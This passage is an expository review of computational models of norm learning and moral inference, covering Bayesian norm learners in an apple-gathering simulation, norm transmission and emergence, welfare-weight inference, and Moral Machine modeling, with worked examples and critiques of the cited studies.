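A learner should learn nothing about a rule for a situation that never arises, because the behaviour it sees is equally probable with and without the rule. Its belief in the rule rises anyway, possibly because the planner looks ahead. An agent under a ban that applies when the river is dirty would try to keep the river clean, so the learner could take an ordinary clean-up as a sign of the ban. Defining a norm as a rule that everybody keeps nearly all the time doesn't exclude such a ban, because nobody has had the chance to break it.

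Many of these false norms do no harm while conditions stay the same, but they still lower the precision figures. Cranefield and colleagues scored behaviour instead, so a false norm that never affected a trip did not lower their learner's score. But a false norm can become harmful if conditions change. If the cleaner left and the river reached 60% dirt, an agent that believed in the ban would stand still when somebody needed to walk over and clean it.

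Language models can make a similar mistake. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a group of models that shared their answers only with models that followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. When the group also had habits that it did not enforce, the newcomer tended to copy those too.

The learner made the opposite mistake with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. After 300 steps, it gave this norm an average probability of only 40%. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner, and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty.

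A learner can miss a norm if it overestimates how often people manage to comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that farmers without a duty to pay make a payment 1% of the time, and the learner thinks that farmers with the duty do so 90% of the time. If it sees one payment and two failures to pay, the likelihood ratio in favor of the duty is about 90 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9, so it has learned almost nothing. If it knew that farmers with the duty succeed only 30% of the time, the ratio would be about 30 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 15. A person who saw the farmer chasing the cleaner with an armful of apples would probably guess that the farmer owed something. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that a better learner would distinguish failing to comply with a norm from having no norm to comply with.

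### The comparison with model-free learners

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that model-free learners need. A model-free learner tries actions and gradually adjusts its estimate of each one's value, without a model of what the action will lead to. One of the works they compare theirs with is *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), which simulated 24 agents that had to settle on which colour of berry to plant. Each agent had its own neural network and could see only part of the world.

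The two kinds of learner had very different starting points, however. The agents in the berry simulation had to discover the rules of the game and create a convention where there was none. The Bayesian learner started with:

- a list of 68 candidate norms that included all the real ones
- a reasonably accurate model of the world and of the other agents
- a full view of everything the others did
- three companions who already followed the norms

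There are about 10 million ways to choose five norms from 68, so 24 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one set, and the learner saw 900 actions. A model-free learner has to use the same experience to learn both the convention and how to move and find food.

The number of steps also doesn't measure computation. The Bayesian learner has to plan under each of the 68 candidate norms to judge how well that norm explains another agent's actions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their method takes more computation and suggest combining the two approaches.

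It would be fairer to compare both kinds of learner in the same world, and a recent benchmark, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), partly does this. It places newcomers in simulated settings such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten agents share an arbitrary rule, such as where to walk or how to queue. Everyone can see when an agent is punished. Model-free learners trained for a million steps on each norm completed their tasks without a violation in only 8% to 13% of tests, and in 2% on unfamiliar layouts.

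The best language model reached 55% after only 200 steps with each norm. It had no list of candidate rules, but it could draw on its training. These results support the claim that trial and error is a slow way to learn norms. Because *NormGym* did not include a Bayesian learner, they don't show how much of such a learner's speed comes from Bayesian inference and how much from its list. One could test this by giving a model-free learner the same 68 rules and model of the world, or by removing some of the real norms from the Bayesian learner's list.

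Köster and colleagues also note that a Bayesian learner can't go beyond its hypothesis space. A model-free learner is slow, but it can discover behaviors that nobody specified in advance.

### Effects on the group

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also compared groups in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with groups in which they followed none. The four agents together earned more with the norms, and their total reward kept rising over time. Few orchards dried out to the point where apples hardly grew back, whereas orchards quickly reached that point in the groups without norms.

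Of the norms, the duties to clean the river made the most difference, since a clean river let more apples grow. The ban on taking apples from sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because nobody ate the apples it saved.

This shows that the norms were good for the group, but it is weaker evidence about learning them. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start and may have produced most of the benefit. A group in which the fourth agent ignored the norms that the others followed would have been a useful comparison.

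### Passing norms to new agents

When agents die or leave, a norm can survive only if newcomers learn it in time. To study this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents, two of each type. Three knew the norms at first. When an agent's lifespan ended, a novice of the same type replaced it, starting with a 5% belief in every candidate norm. The agents chose norms by sampling.

The prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. These agents treat obedience as evidence of a norm, so newcomers keep learning a norm that most others follow. In Savarimuthu's park, by contrast, agents could lose a norm once everyone followed it, because nobody was being punished any more.

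The obligations did not survive reliably, even with lifespans of 600 steps. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, since a learner in the first experiment had picked up most of the obligations in 300 steps. One reason is that a novice could learn a prohibition from all five of the other agents, but could learn a cleaner's obligation only from the one other cleaner. Obligations also came up less often than prohibitions.

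Sampling may have made things worse, because the agents picked a new set of norms every 10 steps, and an agent that failed to pick a duty again abandoned it halfway. If a duty takes 25 steps, the agent has to pick it three times in a row. An agent that is 80% sure of the duty will do this about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and one that is 50% sure will do it one time in eight. Each abandoned duty gives the other agents less reason to believe in it, so they abandon it more often too. Eventually, agents that had complied stopped. A prohibition is less fragile because an agent can keep it for 10 steps, drop it for the next 10, and still have given the others some evidence for it.

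So the forgetting may be due more to this way of choosing norms than to obligations in general. An agent that stuck with a duty until it was done might pass it on much better. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan mention sampling as a possible cause but did not rerun the experiment without it.

People can also lose complicated norms as they pass them on. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had 674 pairs of people choose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour, and paid heavily if they chose the same space. Each person first learned a procedure that an earlier pair had invented. In one procedure, one partner took the cheapest suitable space, the other took the second cheapest, and they swapped roles each round.

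When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't discuss them, they often simplified or lost the procedures. Some stopped taking turns, so the same person always got the better space. When partners could talk again halfway through, the complicated procedures mostly survived. These people lost procedures for a different reason than the simulated agents did, because they knew their own procedures well but their partners knew others. Still, the experiment suggests that being unable to talk put the simulated agents at a disadvantage, since a cleaner that could tell its replacement about the river wouldn't need to be seen cleaning it.

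### Norms that emerge from nothing

In the last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learners, one of each type, and no norms. After 300 steps, the learners had often come to agree on some norms.

This happens because each agent samples norms to try and assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. Suppose one agent happens to pick "don't move while facing east" from the list and tries it for 15 steps. The others see it standing still and take this as a sign that it knows of such a norm. They become more likely to pick the norm themselves, which makes the first agent more confident in it. The initial guess ends up being true because all the agents now follow the norm.

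The researchers tracked agreement with two kinds of average. If two agents are 99% sure of a norm and the third is only 1% sure, the ordinary average is 66%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together) is 21%. The geometric mean is high only if every agent believes in the norm. In the experiment, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean rose sharply later, which means one or two agents came to believe in a norm first and the others then joined them. The curves cover only the five leading norms among those that ended above 95%, so they were bound to rise, and they show how agreement comes about but not how often it does.

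Many of the norms that emerged were useless. The list below shows some of the most common. The run counts are correct only if the published frequencies are shares of the 13 runs, as they appear to be.

- Don't move if the river is more than 55% dirty (8 runs).
- Egalitarians must clean the river if it is more than 30% dirty (8 runs).
- Don't move while facing east (6 runs).
- Don't enter land that isn't yours (4 runs).

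Nothing in the process favours the cleaning duty or the rule about land over the rule about facing east, even though the cleaning duty would help everyone and the rule about land could prevent conflict. An agent incurs a penalty for breaking any norm it believes in, whether or not the norm does any good, and it does not consider what the norm is for. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow. They also cite work suggesting that "silly" norms can help stabilise a system of norms.

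No agent punished another in these experiments, even though a duty to sanction violators is the last of the 68 candidates. The agents followed the norms because their programmers had given them a built-in penalty for violations. If that penalty is high enough, any norm the agents believe in will be stable. Building in a penalty is reasonable for machines whose motives we can design, but it leaves out the problem of members who know the norm and don't care about it.

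In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent learned to predict which behaviour its group would disapprove of and was rewarded for punishing in line with the group. In two simulated collective action problems, this led to norms that reduced free-riding and raised everyone's returns, though the agents could also settle on one norm when a better one was possible.

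Among people, prohibitions can emerge from advice without anyone being punished. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants that certain berries were poisonous to the imaginary Glerks and asked what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Other participants read these answers and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. Participants increasingly left out the reason and wrote only that the child should not eat the berries. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that the berries were forbidden rose from 3.5 among people who had read only the original story to 4.3 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for eating them rose from 3.2 to 3.8.

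Unlike the rule about facing east, the rule against eating purple berries began with a good reason: the berries were poisonous. But someone in the fourth generation who has only heard "don't eat the purple berries" can't tell that the two rules differ in this way, and would presumably keep obeying if the berries stopped being poisonous.

Agents can discard useless norms by checking whether each norm works. Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) added such a check to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*. They simulated doctors at a vertigo clinic, using records from a real one. Every 100 steps, the agents tried out the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs to fit the results. Two of the norms were real protocols, one requiring three standard diagnostic tests and one requiring attendance at teaching sessions, and six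 were false norms drawn from a set of 30. After 5,000 steps, the agents' average belief was 0.87 in the first protocol and 0.80 in the second, higher than in any of the false norms.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation rewarded agents for following the two protocols and penalized them for breaking them, so an agent could have learned the protocols from its own rewards without watching anyone. The check could also remove norms worth keeping. Many real norms, such as dress codes, bring no benefit apart from other people's approval, but an agent that dropped them would have trouble fitting in with the people who follow them.

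The clinic's agents still choose from a list that experts helped to write, just as the apple gatherers choose from their 68 norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents who share a resource instead propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them. They can suggest a rule that no programmer wrote, but they have to state it openly, so a newcomer can read the norm instead of inferring it.

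## Inferring how much people weigh others' welfare

Many choices fall under no particular rule. If someone gives up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house, an observer may learn nothing about local norms, but does learn something about how much the helper cares about the neighbour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this learning as inference about welfare weights and the general principles behind them.

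### A utility that includes other people

The model starts with a selfish agent, whose utility is simply its own welfare, R. Welfare can include knowledge, achievement or liberty as well as pleasure, but the model puts all of it on one scale. A less selfish agent i mixes its own welfare with the welfare of every other agent j:

Uᵢ = (1 − γ) × Rᵢ + γ × Σ αᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ sets how much it cares about j in particular. An agent with γ = 0 is completely selfish.

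Psychologists often use a simpler version with one number per pair of people. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* defines Alice's utility as her own welfare plus λ times Bob's, where λ is her welfare tradeoff ratio towards Bob. Dividing the first formula by 1 − γ gives λ = γα / (1 − γ), so λ equals α when γ is 0.5.

### From principles to people

A society of 20 agents has 380 values of α, and a learner that knew them all would still have no idea how anyone would treat a newcomer. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive α from six principles, each of which is a kind of relationship:

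- self
- kin
- in-group, such as a shared nationality or religion
- all people
- direct reciprocity, which covers a person's own friends and others they cooperate with
- indirect reciprocity, which covers a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends

The weight that agent i gives to agent j is

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wᵖ × fᵖ(i, j)

Here fᵖ(i, j) is 1 if the two agents have relationship p and 0 otherwise, and wᵖ is the weight agent i places on principle p. The extra term φ stands for feelings toward a particular person, such as love or hatred, that no principle explains. The six principle weights add up to one, and γ is one minus the weight on the self principle.

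Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.50 to self, 0.20 to kin, 0.12 to the in-group, 0.08 to direct reciprocity, 0.06 to indirect reciprocity and 0.04 to all people. The last column shows how much another person would have to gain before this agent would give up 10 units to help them.

| Other person | Principles that apply | α | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister in the same group | kin, in-group, all | 0.36 | 28 |
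| Friend in the same group | direct reciprocity, in-group, all | 0.24 | 42 |
| Stranger in the same group | in-group, all | 0.16 | 63 |
| Outsider in the same cooperative community | indirect reciprocity, all | 0.10 | 100 |
| Any other outsider | all | 0.04 | 250 |

Because the weights must add up to one, this agent has only 0.5 left for other people, so without φ its α can't exceed 0.5, even for a sister who is also a friend and a fellow cooperator. The self weight counts against other people twice, once through 1 − γ and again by shrinking α. An agent would have to give others about 62% of its total weight before it could value any single person as much as itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an agent with γ = 0.5 as weighing its own utility equally with other people's, but this is true only for people whose α is 1.

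### Learning from a gift

Suppose an actor can pay 10 units so that a stranger gains 15, and that γ is 0.5. The learner is comparing two hypotheses about the actor, that α for the stranger is 1 and that it is 0.2. (A value of 1 would need some help from φ, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Doing nothing has a utility of 0, and giving has a utility of

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × α × 15

which is 2.5 if α is 1 and −3.5 if α is 0.2. Under softmax choice with β = 0.2, the actor gives with a probability of 0.62 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A gift therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the higher weight. If the learner started with even odds, its probability for the higher weight rises to 65% after a gift and falls to 36% after a refusal.

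The strength of the evidence depends on the stakes.

| Actor pays | Stranger gains | Likelihood ratio for the higher weight if the actor gives | If the actor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 75 | 32 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 60 | 1.8 | 0.015 |

A large sacrifice is strong evidence that the actor cares about others' welfare, because someone who hardly cared would almost never make it. Refusing a small sacrifice that would do others a great deal of good is even stronger evidence that the actor doesn't care. Agreeing to make that small sacrifice is only weak evidence of caring, since even someone who hardly cared would agree more than half the time.

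The learner also sees choices that don't affect the actor's own payoff, such as whether a sister gets 10 or a stranger gets 15. An actor who picks the sister probably values her welfare at least one and a half times as much as the stranger's. Such choices show how people rank others, but not how selfish they are.

### Relationships that the learner can't see

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that the learner can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group. It can't see who is friends with whom, or who belongs to the cooperative community, so it has to infer these relationships from the same choices that it uses to infer the weights:

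P(weights | choices) ∝ Σ P(choices | weights, relationships) × P(weights) × P(relationships)

The sum runs over every possible pattern of friendships and community members. Before seeing any choices, the learner gives each agent a 50% chance of belonging to the community. It expects friendships to be rarer, and the setting in the simulations amounts to a chance of about 12% for each pair. (The published formula for this prior lacks a minus sign. As printed, it would make friendships common.)

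Twenty agents have 190 possible friendships, which can combine in too many ways for any computer to check. The algorithm instead cycles through improving its estimates of each agent's weights, improving its estimates of each group's average, and sampling likely patterns of relationships.

Some generosity is ambiguous when an observer doesn't know who is friends with whom. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention the excuse "I'm not racist! Some of my best friends are black!" Someone who is kind to a few outsiders may care about all people, or only about their own group and those few friends.

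The learner can tell these apart by looking at different people, just as it can tell a norm from a private dislike of pickled fish. Suppose an impartial actor gives every outsider a weight of 1, while a parochial actor gives a weight of 1 to outsiders who are friends and 0.2 to the rest. The actor makes five gifts like the first one in the table. If they go to five different outsiders, the likelihood ratio in favour of impartiality is about 14. If they all go to the same outsider, it is about 6, and further gifts to that person could not raise it above 8.3, because the prior probability that the two are friends is 12%.

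### Borrowing information from the group

As in the hierarchical model of the lawns, the learner uses information about a group as a prior for each member. It assumes that members' weights are normally distributed around the group's average.

Suppose that members of a group give strangers an average weight of 0.2, with a variance of 0.01, so most members are within about 0.1 of the average. A few choices by one member suggest a weight of 0.6, but with a variance of 0.04. The best estimate combines the two figures in proportion to their precision (here in the statistical sense of one divided by the variance):

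(0.2 / 0.01 + 0.6 / 0.04) / (1 / 0.01 + 1 / 0.04) = 35 / 125 = 0.28

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The estimate is much closer to 0.2 than to 0.6 because a true weight of 0.6 would be extremely unusual in this group, and a few choices can easily mislead. If the learner saw 16 times as many choices and they still suggested 0.6, the variance of the individual estimate would fall to 0.0025 and the combined estimate would rise to 0.52.

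The pull towards the average should be weaker in a more varied group. If the group's variance were 0.16, the original few choices would be enough to give an estimate of 0.52. The learner in the simulations doesn't infer each group's variance, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed it in advance. If they set it too low, a generous member of a selfish group would look selfish for a long time.

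### Twenty simulated agents

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups of ten. Each agent had one relative. In some decisions, an actor could accept a loss to give another agent a larger gain. In others, the actor chose which of two agents would benefit. The stakes varied at random, with an average loss of 10 units.

The learner mostly saw its own relatives and group, as a child would. The researchers recorded its estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 decisions. The table totals the counts that Kleiman-Weiner also gives in the thesis.

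| Decisions seen | By the learner's two relatives | By the other eight in its group | By the ten in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 223 | 212 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 457 | 423 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 882 | 860 | 258 |

The learner quickly estimated the weights of its relatives and the rest of its own group, but was still quite uncertain about the other group after 2,000 decisions. This may be only because it had seen fewer of their decisions. By then, it had watched the average member of the other group make 26 decisions, about as many as it had seen from each of the eight members of its own group after the first 500.

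The learner also identified the cooperative community quickly, but was slower to find friendships and made more mistakes about them, partly because there are 190 possible friendships to infer and only 20 memberships. Each decision can also provide evidence about the memberships of everyone involved, but it gives direct evidence about friendship only for the pairs involved. If an outsider's 26 decisions were spread evenly over the other 19 agents, the learner would see only one or two decisions for each pair.

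This simulation used no human data, but later researchers fitted a model of this kind to people's judgments in the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars. As in the travel simulations, the agents followed the choice rule that the learner assumed, which made learning easier.

The observations were also much less noisy than the word "noisy" in the paper's abstract suggests. The simulated agents had a β of 5, so they took the better option more than 99% of the time even when it was better by just 1 unit, and typical stakes were around 10. At this β, the gift of 15 at a cost of 10 would have a likelihood ratio of about 40 million instead of 1.9. Each decision therefore works almost like a strict limit on the weight λ. The random stakes spread these limits evenly between 0 and 1, so ten decisions about one recipient would usually narrow λ to a range less than 0.2 wide. Real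 people are less consistent, so a learner would need to see more of their decisions.

The simulation is also a poor test of the group prior. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present the results as shaded grids, without error figures, and don't compare them with those of a learner that lacks the prior. They also mention that the two groups had similar values. A learner that assumed one average for everybody might therefore have done better, because it could have used what it knew about its own group to infer the other group's values.

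### Whether people make the same inference

*Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) tested whether people can infer welfare weights from very little evidence. Participants saw two choices by each of ten partners. For example, a partner might give up \$12 so that the participant could have \$31. Participants then estimated how likely each partner was to be generous in five other choices, such as one between \$27 for the partner and \$30 for the participant. The money was imaginary, and the participants knew a computer had made up the partners.

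On average, the participants' predictions correlated with those of a Bayesian observer at 0.978 in the first study (63 people) and 0.988 in the second (67 people). These correlations alone don't show much, since anyone would expect a partner who gave twice to give again. The design of the choices provides better evidence. Each of the five generous partners gave up \$14 in total and gave the participant \$125 (\$123 in one case, because of an arithmetic mistake). But one had given up \$29 so that the participant could have \$29, while another had never given up more than \$9. The Bayesian observer inferred weights of 1.53 for the first and 1.04 for the second.

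People's predictions followed the inferred weights, even among partners who had given them the same total. If they had only added up what they received, they would have made the same predictions for those partners. But they distinguished generous partners from selfish ones a little more sharply than the Bayesian observer did, so some may also have paid attention simply to whether the partner gave.

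Anger also followed the inferred weights. Each selfish partner kept \$60 at a cost of \$35 to the participant, but participants were angrier with those whose choices implied a lower weight, such as one who took \$1 instead of letting them have \$35. Gratitude depended mostly on whether the partner had given them the money, though more than half of the ratings for generous partners were already at the top of the scale.

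The prior had a large effect on these estimates. The partner who gave up at most \$9 would have made the same choices with any weight above about a seventh, yet the Bayesian observer estimated the weight at 1.04. Quillien and colleagues had estimated the prior from people's predictions about partners they had not yet seen. It had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.01, which implies that about a third of acquaintances value the participant's welfare more than their own. People may be more optimistic about their acquaintances when the money is imaginary.

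In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), Stanley, Zhang and Lewis asked whether people think of others in terms of continuous weights or sort them into types, such as selfish and generous. In their first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters choose between payoffs and predicted their next choices. A Bayesian model with continuous weights fitted these predictions better than over 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few types.

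Lower scores are better, and the continuous model scored 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best model with types. The paper gives a score of 13,272 for chance, but a model that gave both options a probability of 50% on each of the participants' 13,280 predictions would score about 9,200. By that standard, the best model with types did only slightly better than chance, and a model that never learned (10,684) did worse than chance. The continuous model was still clearly better. On average, it gave the participants' actual answers a probability of about 65%, compared with 53% for the best model with types.

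In simulations, Stanley and colleagues also found that noisy choices make learning harder. After 24 rounds, the correlation between the chooser's true concern for others and the learner's estimate was about 0.94 when choosers were consistent and about 0.82 when they were erratic. Learners that started with a narrow prior took longer to revise their estimates.

### When the observer doesn't know the stakes

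So far the observer has always known what the chooser would give up with each option. A gift is harder to interpret if the observer doesn't know how much the giver has. In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues told participants that a giver had either \$20 or \$100 to share. Participants saw the gift, sometimes without learning which amount the giver had, and judged how much the giver cared about them.

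When the 129 participants couldn't see how much money a giver had started with, they thought that someone who gave \$25 cared less than someone who gave \$20. A person who gives \$20 may be giving everything, but a person who gives \$25 must have had \$100 and kept \$75. The Bayesian model predicts this drop, and its predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.96.

However, people paid too little attention to how common each amount was. When they knew that 20% of givers had \$100, they answered as though 41% did, and when they knew that 80% did, they answered as though 61% did. Similarly, adults in the island experiment responded to group size, but more weakly than the formula predicts.

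The simulated learner of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it has the exact value of each option to everyone. Otherwise, it would have to consider all the possible values and weight each one by its probability, as Horner's model does.

### Other motives behind the same choice

A person can help someone without giving much weight to the other person's welfare. For example, someone with 5 units who gives 1 to a person with none may just dislike inequality. Stanley and colleagues separated this motive from concern for welfare in a second experiment, in which 73 students chose between random payoffs for themselves and one another. Most gave a stranger's payoff some weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. They also disliked being ahead of the other person more than being behind, but when they predicted other people's choices, they initially expected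 them to dislike being behind more.

Observers can consider several motives at once. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, showed people a single decision from a game show in which two players choose whether to split a pot of money or try to steal it. When a player cooperated, observers inferred that the player cared less about money and was more averse to ending up with more than the other player. A learner with only welfare weights would attribute the cooperation entirely to concern for the other player, and would wrongly predict that the player would be just as generous towards someone already richer.

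Relationships also affect behaviour in ways that have little to do with generosity. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who take bites of the same burrito. Observers would guess that they are a couple or close friends, even though neither is making a sacrifice. In the model, such actions cause less discomfort in more intimate relationships. If the two could easily have fetched a knife, they are probably close. The observer learns less if the food truck was about to close and sharing was the only way for both to eat.

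In six experiments with 1,554 people, this model captured what observers inferred about people's desires, surroundings and relationships. Chen and colleagues argue that intimacy differs from how much people value each other's welfare, since coworkers can be strongly invested in one another's success yet remain quite formal. The 2017 model can infer friendship only from how much friends weigh each other's welfare, so it would not be able to use the evidence from the burrito.

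### Adding prohibitions

Someone may also refuse to help because helping would break a rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest an extension that would cover this, in which an agent's basic utility includes a penalty for forbidden actions:

utility = R − δ × D(a)

D(a) measures how badly action a breaks a rule, regardless of the action's consequences, and δ is how much the agent cares about such rules. The penalty for crossing the lawn in the first example works the same way. D can also depend on the intention behind an action, so it could represent the doctrine of double effect.

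Suppose the actor can help the stranger only by telling a lie, and that the penalty for lying is 10 units. Even if the actor gives the stranger a weight of 1, the probability of helping falls from 0.62 to 0.38. This is close to the 0.33 for an actor who has no objection to lying but gives the stranger a weight of only 0.2. A learner that ignored the rule against lying would therefore wrongly infer that the first actor gives the stranger little weight. A learner would have to observe whether the actors help when no lie is necessary to tell them apart.

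Because the penalty is part of basic utility, it also affects anyone who cares about the agent. If Alice gives weight to Bob's utility and Bob hates lying, Alice has a reason not to lie even if she sees nothing wrong with it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues similarly extend the formula so that agents can care about the people their friends care about. They didn't simulate either extension. They cite Ayars and Nichols, among others, on how a learner could work out what is forbidden.

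### What the weights can't represent

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that using one scale for all welfare is a simplification. People sometimes refuse to trade one value for another. A parent would not sell a child at any price, but in the model a large enough gain in one kind of welfare can always make up for a loss in another. The learner also needs a definition of welfare before it can infer anyone's weights, although cultures disagree about what counts as welfare.

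Another limit is that the model doesn't represent what people deserve. Someone may give more to a person who worked harder, or less to one who did something wrong, without caring any more or less about their welfare. The model also treats each relationship as either present or absent, and always mutual, so it can't represent a friendship that only one person takes seriously.

The model also uses the same weights in every situation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a parent who may put their own child first at home but has to treat all the children equally when chaperoning a school trip. If the parent gives their child a weight of 0.5 at home and 0.1 on the trip, a learner that saw equal numbers of choices in each place might settle on about 0.3, which is too low for home and too high for the trip.

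## Estimating moral weights from real judgments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their learner only on simulated agents. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted a model with the same two-level structure to human answers from the Moral Machine website. Visitors to the site see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and decide whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice kills someone. The possible victims are passengers or pedestrians, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some of the pedestrians are crossing against the light. Each session has 13 dilemmas. By October 2017, over 3 million people had given more than 30 million answers.

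None of the victims is the visitor's friend or relative, so the weights apply to features such as age instead of relationships such as kinship. The data can therefore test the two-level structure, but not the six principles of the earlier model.

### From a dilemma to a probability

Kim and colleagues first count the characters each choice would save, along with facts such as how many of them were crossing on red. They then use a fixed table to convert these counts into 18 more abstract features. An old woman, for example, counts as female, old and human. Because characters share features, an answer about an old man is also evidence about old women.

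The model multiplies each feature count by a weight and adds up the results to get the utility u of each outcome. The probability that the visitor chooses to swerve is

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(swerve) − u(stay))))

This is softmax choice with two options and β = 1. Doubling all of a person's weights has the same effect as doubling β, so large weights may mean only that the person answers consistently.

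In one dilemma from the site, the car can hit three elderly people who are crossing on red, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. Suppose the pedestrians are two men and a woman, and the passengers are a man, a woman and a boy. Both sides then have the same numbers of humans, males and females, so these cancel out. The weights in the table are invented.

| Feature | Count if the car swerves | Count if it stays | Weight | Effect on the utility of swerving |
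|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Old | 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Young | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Crossing on red | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Passenger | 0 | 3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The effects add up to −1.3, so this visitor would swerve with a probability of 21%. A visitor who gave old people a weight of 0.3 and youth no weight, but was otherwise the same, would swerve with a probability of 60%. If a learner is trying to tell these two visitors apart, a decision to swerve has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in favour of the second, and a decision to stay has a ratio of 0.5. One answer is therefore weak evidence, and it doesn't show which feature mattered. Someone who let the car go straight on may have wanted to save the boy or may have blamed the pedestrians for ignoring the light.

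### Tying each person to a group

As in the 2017 model, each person's weights vary around a group average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the weight on each feature varies across people in the group and how the weights on different features are correlated. Kim and colleagues estimate Σ from the answers instead of fixing it in advance.

The correlations let the model estimate a person's weights on features they have hardly been asked about. People who value babies highly probably also value pregnant women highly. Suppose the correlation between these two weights is 0.8, and someone's answers put their weight on babies one standard deviation above the group average. The model would estimate their weight on pregnancy to be 0.8 standard deviations above average, even if they had never seen a dilemma with a pregnant woman.

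Kim and colleagues illustrate this with 1,287 answers from 99 people in Denmark. They call the average a "group norm", but it is only an average of preferences and may not match any one person's.

### Predicting the last five answers

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 visitors. They fitted it to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people at a time, and then predicted the remaining five answers of the same people. They compared it with three simpler models:

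- one weight for each character, the same for everyone
- one weight for each feature, the same for everyone
- separate feature weights for each person, with no group

The full model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The first two simpler models also improved, but the third did not, because it learns nothing about one person from another. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracy but don't give the numbers in the text. They credit the full model's advantage over the second model to accounting for individual differences, and its advantage over the third to using information about the group.

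This test varied the number of people but not the number of answers per person. It also treated each sample as one group, although its members were drawn from across the site. The results therefore support borrowing information from other visitors, but they don't show that a country or a culture is the right group to borrow from.

Response times provide a separate check on the model, because Kim and colleagues did not use them to fit it. The 1,727 American visitors took longer, on average, over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. This suggests that the weights capture something of what makes a dilemma hard.

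### What the group adds when answers are few

A rough calculation shows how the balance between the person and the group should change as the person gives more answers. Under the sigmoid rule, the learner gains the most information about a weight when the person is torn between the options. If the two outcomes differ by 1 on the corresponding feature, such an answer adds 0.25 to the statistical precision of the estimate. Suppose weights within the group have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a precision of 4. Partial pooling then gives the following shares.

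| Answers from the person | Share of the estimate from their own answers | Share from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 67% |
| 13 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 86% | 14% |
| 500 | 97% | 3% |

Real dilemmas vary several features at once, so a person's own answers would usually count for less than this. After eight answers, the model's estimate for that person depends mostly on the group.

The group affects predictions most for features the person was never asked about. If someone has judged no dilemmas involving pregnant women, a model with no group and a prior centred on zero predicts a 50% chance that they will save a pregnant woman over a victim who differs only in not being pregnant. If the group's average weight on pregnancy is 1, the hierarchical model predicts a 73% chance.

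Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared a model that used a group prior with separate estimates for each person, using simulated visitors whose weights they knew. With eight answers per person, the model with the group prior did better in every test, even when the weights were skewed and the prior wrongly assumed a normal distribution. However, they gave the model the true group average and covariance, which a real learner would have to estimate.

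They also trained a neural network on 2,000 simulated visitors. When the weights were skewed, the network predicted better than the hierarchical model, even though it didn't use information about who was answering. Further training on a person's own eight answers made no significant difference. A model can evidently predict well just from what most people prefer, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that it has found any one person's weights.

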